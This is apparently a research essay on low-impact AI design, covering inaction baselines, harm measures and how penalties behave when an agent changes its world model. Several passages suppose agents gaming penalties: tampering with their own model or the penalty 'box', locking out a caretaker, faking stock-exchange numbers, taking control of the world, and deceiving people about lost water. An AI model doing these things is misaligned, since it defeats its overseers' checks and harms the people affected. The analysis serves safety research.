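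Bennett's account also casts doubt on the moral importance of the no-op. Sepielli sets out the argument in *How to Challenge Common-Sense Morality*. If doing harm differs from allowing it only in whether few or most of the available movements would have led to the harm, and if that difference doesn't matter morally in itself, then doing harm is no worse than allowing it. This conflicts with common sense. As Woollard observes, sending poisoned food to starving people seems obviously wrong, while sending nothing seems permissible. A penalty that never applies to inaction fits the common-sense view. A designer who accepts Bennett's argument could still want such a penalty for a practical reason, since an agent held responsible for every harm it failed to prevent would have reason to intervene everywhere.

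### The same car with different controls

An engineer who builds a self-driving car can let the agent choose the angle of the wheel, the change in that angle, or the car's position in its lane. In each case the natural no-op is zero. Halfway round a bend, the three zeros mean different things:

- A wheel angle of zero sends the car straight on and off the road.
- No change in the angle keeps the car turning, so it stays on the road until the bend ends.
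- No change in lane position makes the car follow the road.

The car, the road and the possible routes are identical, but spilling the coffee is penalized under the third description and not under the first. In the third, the engineer has built a safe policy into the controls, perhaps without thinking of it as a decision about side effects.

The length of a time step also matters. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 20 centimetres in a hundredth of a second and 40 metres in two seconds. If the agent compares only the next states, the car is still on the road after a short no-op, so the coffee counts, whereas a long no-op includes the crash.

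Software has the same ambiguity. Suppose an email program is scheduled to send a message at noon. The message will go out if the agent issues no command, but it may not if the agent's account is suspended. A designer who writes "do nothing" in a specification has to say which case they mean.

### Harm compared with a default

Definitions of harm have to name a default as well. Under the measure proposed by Richens and colleagues, changing the default can completely change the result. In their example of two treatments with the same survival rate, the default was no treatment, so neither giving nor withholding the treatment that cured 60% of patients harmed anyone. If that treatment is the default instead, as it might be in a hospital where it is standard care, withholding it harms 30% of patients, because half of the 60% it can cure would die without it. The other treatment, which killed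 20%, then harms 16% of patients instead of 10%, assuming the effects of the two treatments are independent.

A default action also gives an odd answer when there is a backup cause. Woollard notes that the push destroys the vehicle even if somebody else would have pushed it otherwise. If we simply compare the push with inaction, it does no harm, because the vehicle is lost either way. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern use a theory of causation that allows for backup causes. They also replace the default action with a default utility, which is a level of well-being. An act is harmful only if it causes an outcome below that level. A robot that keeps a cup of coffee it could have given to a passer-by leaves them worse off than they might have been, but not below the default, so it does not harm them. The designer then doesn't have to define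 inaction but must decide how well off people should be by default, which is even more plainly a judgement about what ought to happen.

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare two real actions directly, so neither has to count as doing nothing. They define the harm rate of action $a$ relative to a reference action $a'$ as the share of people in state $x$ who do worse under $a$:

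$$HR(x; a, a') = P\big(Y(a) < Y(a') \mid x\big)$$

$Y(a)$ is the outcome a person would have under action $a$. The agent receives this outcome minus $\beta$ times the harm rate. In the paper's example, four patients each have surgery or medication on two occasions. Surgery both times gives the best total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery the first time and medication the second gives a total of 29 and lowers the harm rate from a half to a quarter.

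The second plan has a low harm rate partly because medication is the reference. Li and colleagues set the order of the actions beforehand, for example by how aggressive each treatment is. If surgery were the reference, medication would count as harming every patient who does better with surgery.

Direct comparison also doesn't remove the need to know what would have happened to the same person under the other action. If outcomes follow bell curves with means $r$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between a person's two possible outcomes, the harm rate is

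$$\Phi\left(\frac{r(x,a') - r(x,a)}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_{a'}^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_{a'}}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the $\sigma$ terms are standard deviations. Suppose surgery averages 6, medication averages 5, and both have a standard deviation of 2. The harm rate is 36% if the two outcomes are unrelated and 13% if their correlation is 0.9. No data can reveal $\rho$, because nobody has both treatments at once. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values.

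### Agreeing on the default beforehand

If no description of inaction is natural, the parties could agree on one. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes insuring software agents action by action. The contract specifies a safe default to compare each action with, which is the least committing action that still serves the same intention. The default for sending an email is saving a draft, the default for paying an invoice is preparing the payment for approval, and the default for deleting a database table is recording the proposed deletion without carrying it out.

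The agent pays a toll for each action $a$, equal to the extra risk compared with its default $a^0$:

$$c(a) = \rho(\text{loss after } a) - \rho(\text{loss after } a^0)$$

Here $\rho$ is a measure of risk, not a correlation. If the result is negative, the toll is zero, as with a truncated penalty. The operator cannot change the default after seeing the toll, and so cannot lower an action's toll by switching to a riskier comparison. Chen acknowledges that the toll has no definite value until the parties have fixed the default, the measure of risk and what the agent will do afterwards.

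The contract needs a no-op as well as a safe default. An action carries a toll only if, compared with the no-op, it changes something outside the agent, such as a bank balance or a database, and the agent cannot undo that change freely and at once. Thinking carries no toll because it changes nothing outside the agent.

This is sensible for office work, where saving a draft usually does no harm, but saving a draft can be more dangerous than sending it. Suppose an agent wants to email a warning about a gas leak, and the expected loss is 1 if it sends the warning and 10 if it only saves a draft. The toll for sending is $1 - 10 = -9$, which counts as zero, and the toll for saving the draft is zero by definition. Because both tolls are zero, the contract gives the agent no reason to prefer sending the warning, even though that might save lives.

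Chen also gives the agent a limited budget for tolls. The agent can take an action only if a cautious estimate of its toll fits within the remaining budget. With a budget of 10 and estimates of 4, 5 and 3, the agent can take the first two actions but not the third. The system then either blocks the third action, replaces it with its safe default or asks a human.

A designer could go further and make asking a human the default for everything. The penalty would then depend on the answer the agent predicts. Suppose deleting a file destroys an option worth 1, and the manager approves 90% of such requests. Deleting the file without permission would carry an average penalty of only 0.1, because asking would have led to the same deletion 90% of the time. This penalty shrinks as the agent becomes more confident of approval, which gives it less reason to ask.

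The designer can restore that reason by comparing the deletion with a request that nobody has answered yet, like Chen's draft payment, which remains a draft until somebody approves it. This works for a file, which can wait, but a car on the winding road will crash if it is still waiting for an answer at the next bend.

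## When the baseline is described in a doubtful ontology

After deciding what counts as doing nothing, a designer still has to describe the baseline in terms of some world model. That model's ontology may leave out something that matters. If the agent later replaces the ontology with a better one, the baseline will be recorded in terms the agent no longer uses.

### A bucket beside a pool

In *Reversible changes*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) imagines a robot that can reach its destination by wading through a shallow pool. A bucket in front of the pool holds water with a slightly different balance of salts. The robot's fastest route is to run through the pool, kicking the bucket into it on the way.

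Whether a robot can reverse emptying a bucket of water into a pool depends on what people care about. If they care only about the amount of water, the robot can refill the bucket from the pool. If they had balanced the water's salts for an industrial process, restoring the mixture takes a lot of work. If the water came from the last bath a widow's husband took, the exact molecules may matter to her, and nobody can bring them back together.

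Armstrong's example is about how detailed a penalty's description of the world should be. To isolate the baseline's role, suppose the agent's first model has only two states, "bucket full" and "bucket empty". The agent can get from either state to the other, so kicking the bucket over carries no undiscounted penalty. The agent records the starting state as "bucket full". Later it adopts a model with three states: the bucket holds its original water (O), holds water from a refill (F), or is empty (E).

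| From | To O | To F | To E |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the bucket is now empty. If the old record meant O, the agent has lost one state out of three, and the relative reachability penalty is $1/3$. If the record meant F, the agent has lost nothing. An agent with credence $p$ that the record meant O therefore expects a penalty of

$$p \times \tfrac{1}{3} + (1-p) \times 0 = \frac{p}{3}$$

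Refilling the bucket makes no difference, because the same states can be reached from F and E. The deviation measure and the actual state are the same in both cases, so the only difference comes from how the agent interprets its record.

An absolute penalty can make a misreading dangerous. Suppose nobody has touched the bucket and it still holds the original water. If the record meant F, the agent now has an option that the baseline lacks, and an absolute penalty counts this as a deviation. The expected penalty is $(1-p)/3$ for leaving the bucket alone and $p/3$ for kicking it over, so the agent has a reason to kick it over if $p$ is below a half.

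The agent could avoid this mistake by reasoning backwards. No action produces original water, so a bucket that holds it now must have held it at the start, and $p = 1$. But once the bucket is empty, the agent has to get $p$ from somewhere else.

### Translating the record

In 2011, De Blanc proposed a method for carrying a goal from an old ontology to a new one. One of his examples is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, so its goal no longer has an obvious meaning.

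De Blanc's method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. A matrix $T^x$ gives the probabilities of moving between states for each action $x$, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. A program then searches for two maps. The first, $\phi$, turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The second, which de Blanc calls $\phi^{-1}$ although it may not be a true inverse, turns each old state into a distribution over new ones.

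The program chooses the maps so that each model can stand in for the other as well as possible. To predict an action's result in the new model, we can translate the new state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. The program tries to bring this prediction close to the new model's own:

$$\phi^{-1}\, T_0^x\, \phi \approx T_1^x$$

It does the same in the other direction, and also tries to make the two models predict the same sensor readings. It measures the remaining error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

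De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a four-square corridor and then discovers a fifth square. Its goal is to stand at the right-hand end, and its sensors detect only the two ends. The best of ten runs matched each old end with the corresponding new end and split the new middle square about equally between the two old middle ones. The translated goal was still to stand at the right-hand end, as we would expect.

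A goal assigns values to old states, so it is translated with $\phi$, which maps a new state to the old states that correspond to it. A stored baseline is itself an old state, so it has to be translated with $\phi^{-1}$. In the corridor, this leaves a record of "right-hand end" unchanged. A record of "second square from the left" becomes a 71.5% chance of the new second square, a 27% chance of the middle square and a 1.4% chance of the left-hand end. An agent that has never moved from the second square would then receive a discounted unreachability penalty of about 0.03 per step with $\gamma = 0.9$.

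Repeated translation makes this worse. If the agent translates the record of the second square into the five-square model and back, it recovers the same square with 85% probability. After a second round trip, the probability drops to 74%. An agent whose model changes often should therefore keep the original record and translate from it each time.

We can apply de Blanc's criterion to the bucket. Let the actions be waiting, kicking and refilling, and suppose that refilling a full bucket does nothing. The best $\phi$ sends O and F to "full" and E to "empty". The only number left to choose is $p$, the share of "full" that $\phi^{-1}$ assigns to O. The part of the error that depends on it is

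$$-2\ln p - 3\ln(1-p)$$

The 2 is the number of actions that leave original water in place, which are waiting and refilling. The 3 comes from the same two actions, which also leave refilled water in place, and from refilling an empty bucket. The error is smallest at $p = 2/5$, so the expected penalty for an empty bucket is $2/15$, or about 0.13. With an absolute penalty, leaving an untouched bucket alone would incur a penalty of 0.20, so the agent would do better by kicking it over.

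If refilling means emptying the bucket first, $p$ falls to $1/5$. If we add another action that leaves the water alone, such as walking away, $p$ rises to $3/7$. None of these changes affects what was in the bucket when the agent made its record, but they alter $p$ because de Blanc requires the maps to depend only on the structure of the two models.

This may be reasonable for a goal, since there may be no other evidence about how to extend it. But a baseline such as the starting state is a fact about a particular moment. A photograph, a receipt or somebody's memory may help establish it, and the agent should use that evidence before relying on the structure of its models. De Blanc himself described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies.

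### How a change of model affects each baseline

The starting-state baseline requires the agent to interpret a single old record. The inaction baseline also requires it to forecast everything that would have happened since. If a model predicts the result of one no-op correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will predict 100 no-ops in a row correctly only about 37% of the time.

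The agent observes the actual state but forecasts the inaction baseline, so any error in the forecast looks like an effect of the agent. Suppose a caretaker changes the water every evening, but the agent's model of inaction leaves this out. The forecast then wrongly has the original water still in the bucket, and the agent is penalized $1/3$ at every step after the first evening. An agent that learns by trial and error could find that locking the gate before the caretaker arrives prevents the penalty. The proof that this baseline removes the incentive to interfere assumes that the forecast is correct.

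The stepwise baseline limits the same error to one step, because the next comparison starts from the bucket as the caretaker left it. It also needs no translation, since the agent can describe the previous state in its new model. But this means it can miss a loss. The next table shows what happens when an agent kicks the bucket over while using the two-state model and then adopts the three-state one.

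| Baseline | Penalty at the kick, in the old model | Penalty per step after the change, in the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0 | $p/3$ |
| Inaction | 0 | $p/3$, if nobody else would have changed the water |
| Stepwise | 0 | 0 |

With the stepwise baseline, the agent is never penalised for the lost water. The agent could not describe the loss when it kicked the bucket over, and by the time it could, the empty bucket was part of the baseline. The other two baselines do penalise the loss, but too late to save the water. If the agent had only poured the water into a jar, a discounted penalty from either of those two baselines would give it a reason to pour the water back, but a stepwise penalty would not.

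A new model can also remove distinctions. Naiff and Goel give the example of people who lose their faith and no longer think that private blasphemy has a high impact. If the agent's next model treats all water alike, the starting-state penalty for the lost water disappears, even if the owner still wants that water.

### Billions of variables

Armstrong and Levinstein tried to make a baseline depend less on any single description of the world. They sort possible worlds into cells by the values of a huge number of unrelated variables, and treat worlds in the same cell as equivalent. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They think it would take millions or even billions of such variables to constrain a superintelligent agent.

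For each cell, the agent compares the probability given that the agent started and the probability given that its start signal failed. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, so 300 yes-or-no variables give about $2 \times 10^{90}$ cells. The idea is that an agent could hardly gain great power without disturbing some of the variables. The designer has to leave out any variable too closely tied to whether the agent is running, such as the agent's own electricity use. The whole county's electricity use can stay in if the agent's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

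Nobody has to measure the variables or define them perfectly. The designer could define the closing numbers of the stock exchange as the output of a particular wire. In a world without a stock exchange, that wire might carry noise or nothing at all. Armstrong and Levinstein accept this because the variable still sorts worlds into cells even when the exchange no longer exists. If the exchange would have closed anyway, the wire is probably dead with or without the agent, and there is no penalty. If the agent destroys the exchange, the wire carries numbers without the agent and nothing with it, so the variable differs between the two cases.

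The weakness is that an agent could destroy the exchange and send out plausible numbers in its place. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an extremely powerful agent could take control of the world and set the variables to whatever values it wanted. They intend the penalty to stop the agent before it takes control.

The formula also handles large numbers of variables poorly. The penalty is the largest difference in probability for any one cell. Suppose each of 20 independent variables has a 70% chance of being "high" without the agent and a 30% chance with it. The most likely cell has a probability of only $0.7^{20}$, or about 0.0008, so the penalty cannot exceed 0.0008 even though the agent has changed every variable. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that softer versions of the formula could also work. For example, a designer could compare the probabilities one variable at a time, and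 the difference here would be 0.4.

Naiff and Goel's version compares the values of the variables in the two worlds and averages the largest gap over chance. It has the opposite problem if the two worlds vary independently. Two worlds with 20 such variables would match on all of them only about twice in 100,000 tries, even if the agent changed nothing.

The approach seems better suited to a takeover than to the bucket. The agent can pour away the widow's bath water without a penalty unless one of the variables happens to depend on it. Adding more variables brings in things nobody cares about. Naiff and Goel describe an agent that calculates its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing all humans would be trivial by comparison.

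Even a good list of variables is useful only while the agent keeps using it. Lindner and colleagues warned that an advanced agent may change its own features to make better predictions. Suppose it finds that it can plan its route just as well without distinguishing original water from refilled water. If the penalty uses the agent's current model, merging the two states simplifies planning and also removes a penalty of $\lambda/3$.

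Naiff and Goel compare an agent tampering with its world model to one tampering with its reward signal. They think the incentive to tamper with a world model is even greater, because changing the model can also help the agent achieve its goals in the world. Armstrong and Levinstein note that an agent committed to low impact should want its later versions to keep the commitment, but they don't find this fully reassuring. If the designer defines the probability estimate as "the output of that box over there", the agent can modify the box. Changing how the system preprocesses its inputs could have the same effect.

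### Whether a measure needs human values

Armstrong uses the bucket to argue that no measure of irreversibility can work without some information about human preferences. Sometimes the robot must leave the bucket alone, sometimes it may kick it, and sometimes it should kick it. Armstrong says that only human preferences distinguish these cases.

Turner replied in the comments that this was the wrong framing. When an agent cannot observe the whole state of the world, his attainable utility penalty uses rewards defined over the agent's sensory inputs, so he saw no need to think about molecules or ontologies. He also expected a reasonably farsighted agent to walk around the bucket, because kicking it would change what the agent could achieve on most goals, and he saw no real risk in leaving it alone. Armstrong answered that this was true of the bucket but not of everything like it, and that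 an agent that avoids every action some goal would count as irreparable harm will never act at all.

Defining rewards over observations helps with translating a baseline. If the agent has stored a camera image, the pixels stay the same when its model changes. But if the camera cannot distinguish original water from refilled water, and the agent never later sees anything that depends on the difference, such as the widow's reaction, every reward function over its images gives both the same value. The agent could then kick the bucket over, refill it and be penalised only for the delay. A salt sensor would change this, so the choice of sensors, like the choice of ontology, largely determines which changes the agent can be penalised for.

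De Blanc considered and rejected goals defined entirely over sensory inputs. Designers care about changes in the environment, and a signal that reports those changes is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate. His own method assumes that the agent's sensors never change, and he left open the problem of how to handle replaced sensors.

Krakovna thought the talk of molecules distracted from Armstrong's main point, that a measure without human values cannot reflect whether the water in the bucket is valuable. She accepted that attainable utility might give the same answer under many representations of the world, but only if they are consistent with the true reward. A representation is consistent only if it distinguishes states that differ in true reward. When the widow wants the original water, a model that merges O and F is inconsistent. A designer who does not know the true reward cannot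 check whether a representation is consistent with it.

Passing the test isn't enough for relative reachability, because two models that pass can give different penalties. Suppose the owner cares only about how much water there is. The two-state and three-state models are both consistent with the owner's reward, but kicking the bucket over has a penalty of zero in the first and $1/3$ in the second. The designer would need the coarsest consistent model, and finding it also requires knowing the true reward.

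Two other commenters suggested ways to avoid relying on human values. Michael Cohen pointed out that for most goals the particular atoms don't matter, so the agent loses roughly the time and effort needed to make the mixture again. With $\gamma = 0.99$, losing a mixture that takes two steps to replace would reduce the value attainable for such a goal by about 2%, compared with 63% for one that takes 100 steps. This ranks the industrial mixture above ordinary pool water, as we would want, but it fails for the bath water, which matters to hardly anybody except the widow.

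Donald Hobson looked at later consequences instead. Two buckets may be identical, but the robot should treat them differently if somebody is about to pour one into a pool and the other into a nuclear reactor that explodes when the salts are wrong. Hobson proposed taking quantities that are useful for predicting the future and comparing their values with what they would have been if the robot had done nothing. Armstrong replied that people's idea of "similar enough" does not match any such physical measure. Purple-tinted alcohol is similar enough if people just need some liquid, but with the bath water any change is irreversible.

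The disagreement narrowed in 2020, in the comments on Victoria Krakovna's post about baselines. Koen Holtman asked how a penalty without human values could choose between driving over one human, several pigeons or several cats. Turner distinguished preventing catastrophic power-seeking from preventing ordinary side effects. He thought a clean solution to the first would not need information about human values, but a full solution to the second would. For example, breaking a vase on the other side of the planet would not affect what the agent itself could achieve. Krakovna wanted to use as little information about human values as possible but doubted that designers could avoid it altogether.

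Armstrong's argument seems right for side effects like the lost bath water. The bucket example doesn't test Turner's claim about power-seeking, which is plausible because an agent that gains enough power becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, however we describe the world.

A commenter on Turner's post *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019) objected that if a penalty needs human values, designers might do better to teach the agent those values directly. Another commenter replied that small errors in a learned goal might be catastrophic, while small errors in a set of auxiliary goals probably would not be. Naiff and Goel write that people who disagree about whether an invasion is good can still agree that it has a large impact. Armstrong thinks a penalty needs only some human preferences.

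Krakovna told AXRP that a useful measure without any human values was probably impossible. She suggested putting preferences into the representation, the weights on different options, or both. In the bucket example, if O has weight $w_O$, the expected loss is $p\,w_O$. Here $w_O$ is how much the original water matters and $p$ is the probability that the baseline contained it, so learning one does not determine the other.

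### Freezing, recomputing or keeping several

If the agent's model changes, the designer can keep the baseline frozen in the ontology they approved. The agent can plan with any model it likes, but the penalty is still computed in the old ontology. Naiff and Goel suggest something similar for learned penalties, such as a separate impact classifier whose training doesn't alter the world model. Freezing the baseline prevents the agent from lowering its penalty by revising its model. But the frozen penalty will never count a loss that the old ontology cannot describe, so the agent still isn't penalized for kicking over the widow's bucket. The agent must also keep translating what it now knows into the old ontology's states.

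The law on land ownership shows another problem. Kaj Sotala, in a comment on the same post by TurnTrout, recalled that American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land to an indefinite height. This worked until people could fly, when a strict reading would have made every transcontinental flight a series of trespasses. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala thinks lawmakers resolved the question by asking which rule served people's other interests, but a frozen baseline gives an agent no way to do this.

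Another response is to recompute the baseline whenever the model changes. If this resets the baseline to the present state, the agent loses its record of earlier damage and gains a reason to change its model. Suppose the agent's model contains all three states, the record clearly shows O, and the agent kicks the bucket over. With $\lambda = 1$, it incurs a penalty of $1/3$ per step. The total penalty is about 33 if the next model change is 100 steps away, but only about 3 if the agent can bring the change forward to step 10.

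Recomputing the baseline from the original evidence, such as sensor logs from the first day, would be better because the loss would count even after the model changes. But if several new models fit the evidence equally well, the agent can still lower its penalty by choosing the one that makes O least likely. The designer would need to ensure that the agent chooses its model only for predictive accuracy.

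The agent could instead keep a baseline for every candidate ontology. De Blanc suggested that designers could define a goal in one ontology and translate it into many others before switching the agent on. For a penalty, let $L_j(a)$ be the loss from action $a$ according to ontology $j$, and let $c_j$ be the agent's credence in that ontology. The agent can average the losses or take the worst:

$$L_{\text{avg}}(a) = \sum_j c_j L_j(a), \qquad L_{\text{worst}}(a) = \max_j L_j(a)$$

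Suppose reaching the other side of the pool is worth 1. The robot can kick the bucket over on the way or take a slightly slower route around it. One ontology describes only the amount of water, another distinguishes original from refilled water, and a third describes every molecule. In the third, both routes permanently rule out most of the molecular arrangements that would have been possible if the robot had stood still. The numbers below are illustrative.

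| Plan | Amount only (credence 0.6) | Original or refilled (0.3) | Every molecule (0.1) | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go around the bucket | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Kick the bucket over | 0 | $1/3$ | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.9 |

With the worst case, both routes have the same penalty, so no weight $\lambda$ makes the robot go around the bucket. The robot stands still if $\lambda$ is above about 1.1, and if it is lower, the robot takes the faster route and kicks the bucket over.

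The problem arises whenever every action except the no-op has a loss of at least $\ell$ in some candidate ontology. The robot then acts only for a reward above $\lambda\ell$, however harmless the action. This becomes more likely as the list of candidate ontologies grows. Armstrong makes a similar point about avoiding everything that could be irreversible for some goal.

With the starting-state baseline, even standing still may incur the largest loss, because one of the ontologies may include the date, which no plan can restore. Every plan then has the same penalty, so the penalty doesn't affect the choice, and the robot kicks the bucket over. Depending on the baseline, planning for the worst case can therefore either stop the agent from acting or remove its reason to be careful.

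Naiff and Goel propose a similar worst-case rule for combining two people's impact measures, $d_A$ and $d_B$. They suggest $\max(d_A, d_B)$, so that an act counts as impactful if it is impactful to anyone. This should work when the people broadly agree, but in a large enough group somebody will probably object to each possible action.

Averaging works better in the pool example. With $\lambda = 5$, the agent crosses the pool, and it goes around the bucket unless the faster route saves more than 0.5 units of reward. But averaging gives little protection against a loss that only an unlikely ontology can describe. It also requires measuring losses on a common scale. As with the broken vase, splitting one state into two changes the penalty. Dividing "empty" into "upright" and "on its side" would lower it from $1/3$ to $1/4$.

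The designer could ignore all ontologies with a credence below, say, 5% and then take the worst case among the rest. In the example this changes nothing, because the molecular ontology has a credence of 10%. But if we split it into three versions that differ only in detail, each falls below 5% and the designer ignores them all. The result therefore depends on whether the designer counts them as one ontology or three.

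A large disagreement between ontologies may be more useful as a reason to ask a person. Kicking the bucket has no penalty in one of the first two models and a substantial penalty in the other, and the owner could say at once whether the difference matters. Asking works best before the agent acts, while somebody can still test the water.

### A hedge that presupposes an ontology

All the methods for combining baselines need a list of candidate ontologies, credences in them, translations between them and a common scale for their losses. These belong to a larger model, in which a state consists of an ontology and a state described in it, so a hedge against choosing the wrong ontology also depends on an ontology. If none of the candidates distinguishes the original water from refilled water, the agent will assign zero loss to kicking the bucket over, whether it averages the losses or takes the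 worst case.

De Blanc noticed the same structure. He separated uncertainty about which model is correct from uncertainty about the state of the world within a model, but suggested we might want to remove the distinction. The designer would then specify one model, give values to only some of its states, and have the agent extend those values to the rest. The circularity remains, because the designer still chooses the model and somebody has to decide what counts as a good extension.

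The designer could use people's ontology instead of the agent's, and try to preserve what people could achieve as they themselves judge it. But people's models can also be wrong. John Wentworth, commenting on the same post by TurnTrout, gave the example of people who believe in ghosts and care whether the ghosts are happy. An agent that is supposed to preserve these people's ability to reach outcomes they expect to be good can do so by deceiving them. Nor can it preserve the ghosts' real happiness, because the ghosts don't exist.

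The bucket has the same problem even though the water is real. Suppose the agent kicks the bucket over, refills it and says nothing. The widow still believes the bucket holds her husband's bath water. A penalty that compares her beliefs with the baseline would be zero, although she has lost what she wanted to keep. Turner acknowledged this kind of problem in his reply to Wentworth. He gave the example of an AI that distracts people from noticing that they are about to drive off a cliff, because noticing would lower their estimate of what they can achieve.

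Hedging still helps despite the circularity. An agent that considers three ontologies will notice losses that an agent with one would miss, as long as at least one of the three can describe them. Keeping raw evidence also helps, because the agent can reinterpret an old sensor log using a later model. But the designer has to choose the sensors beforehand, and a camera pointed at the bucket would not have recorded the salts.
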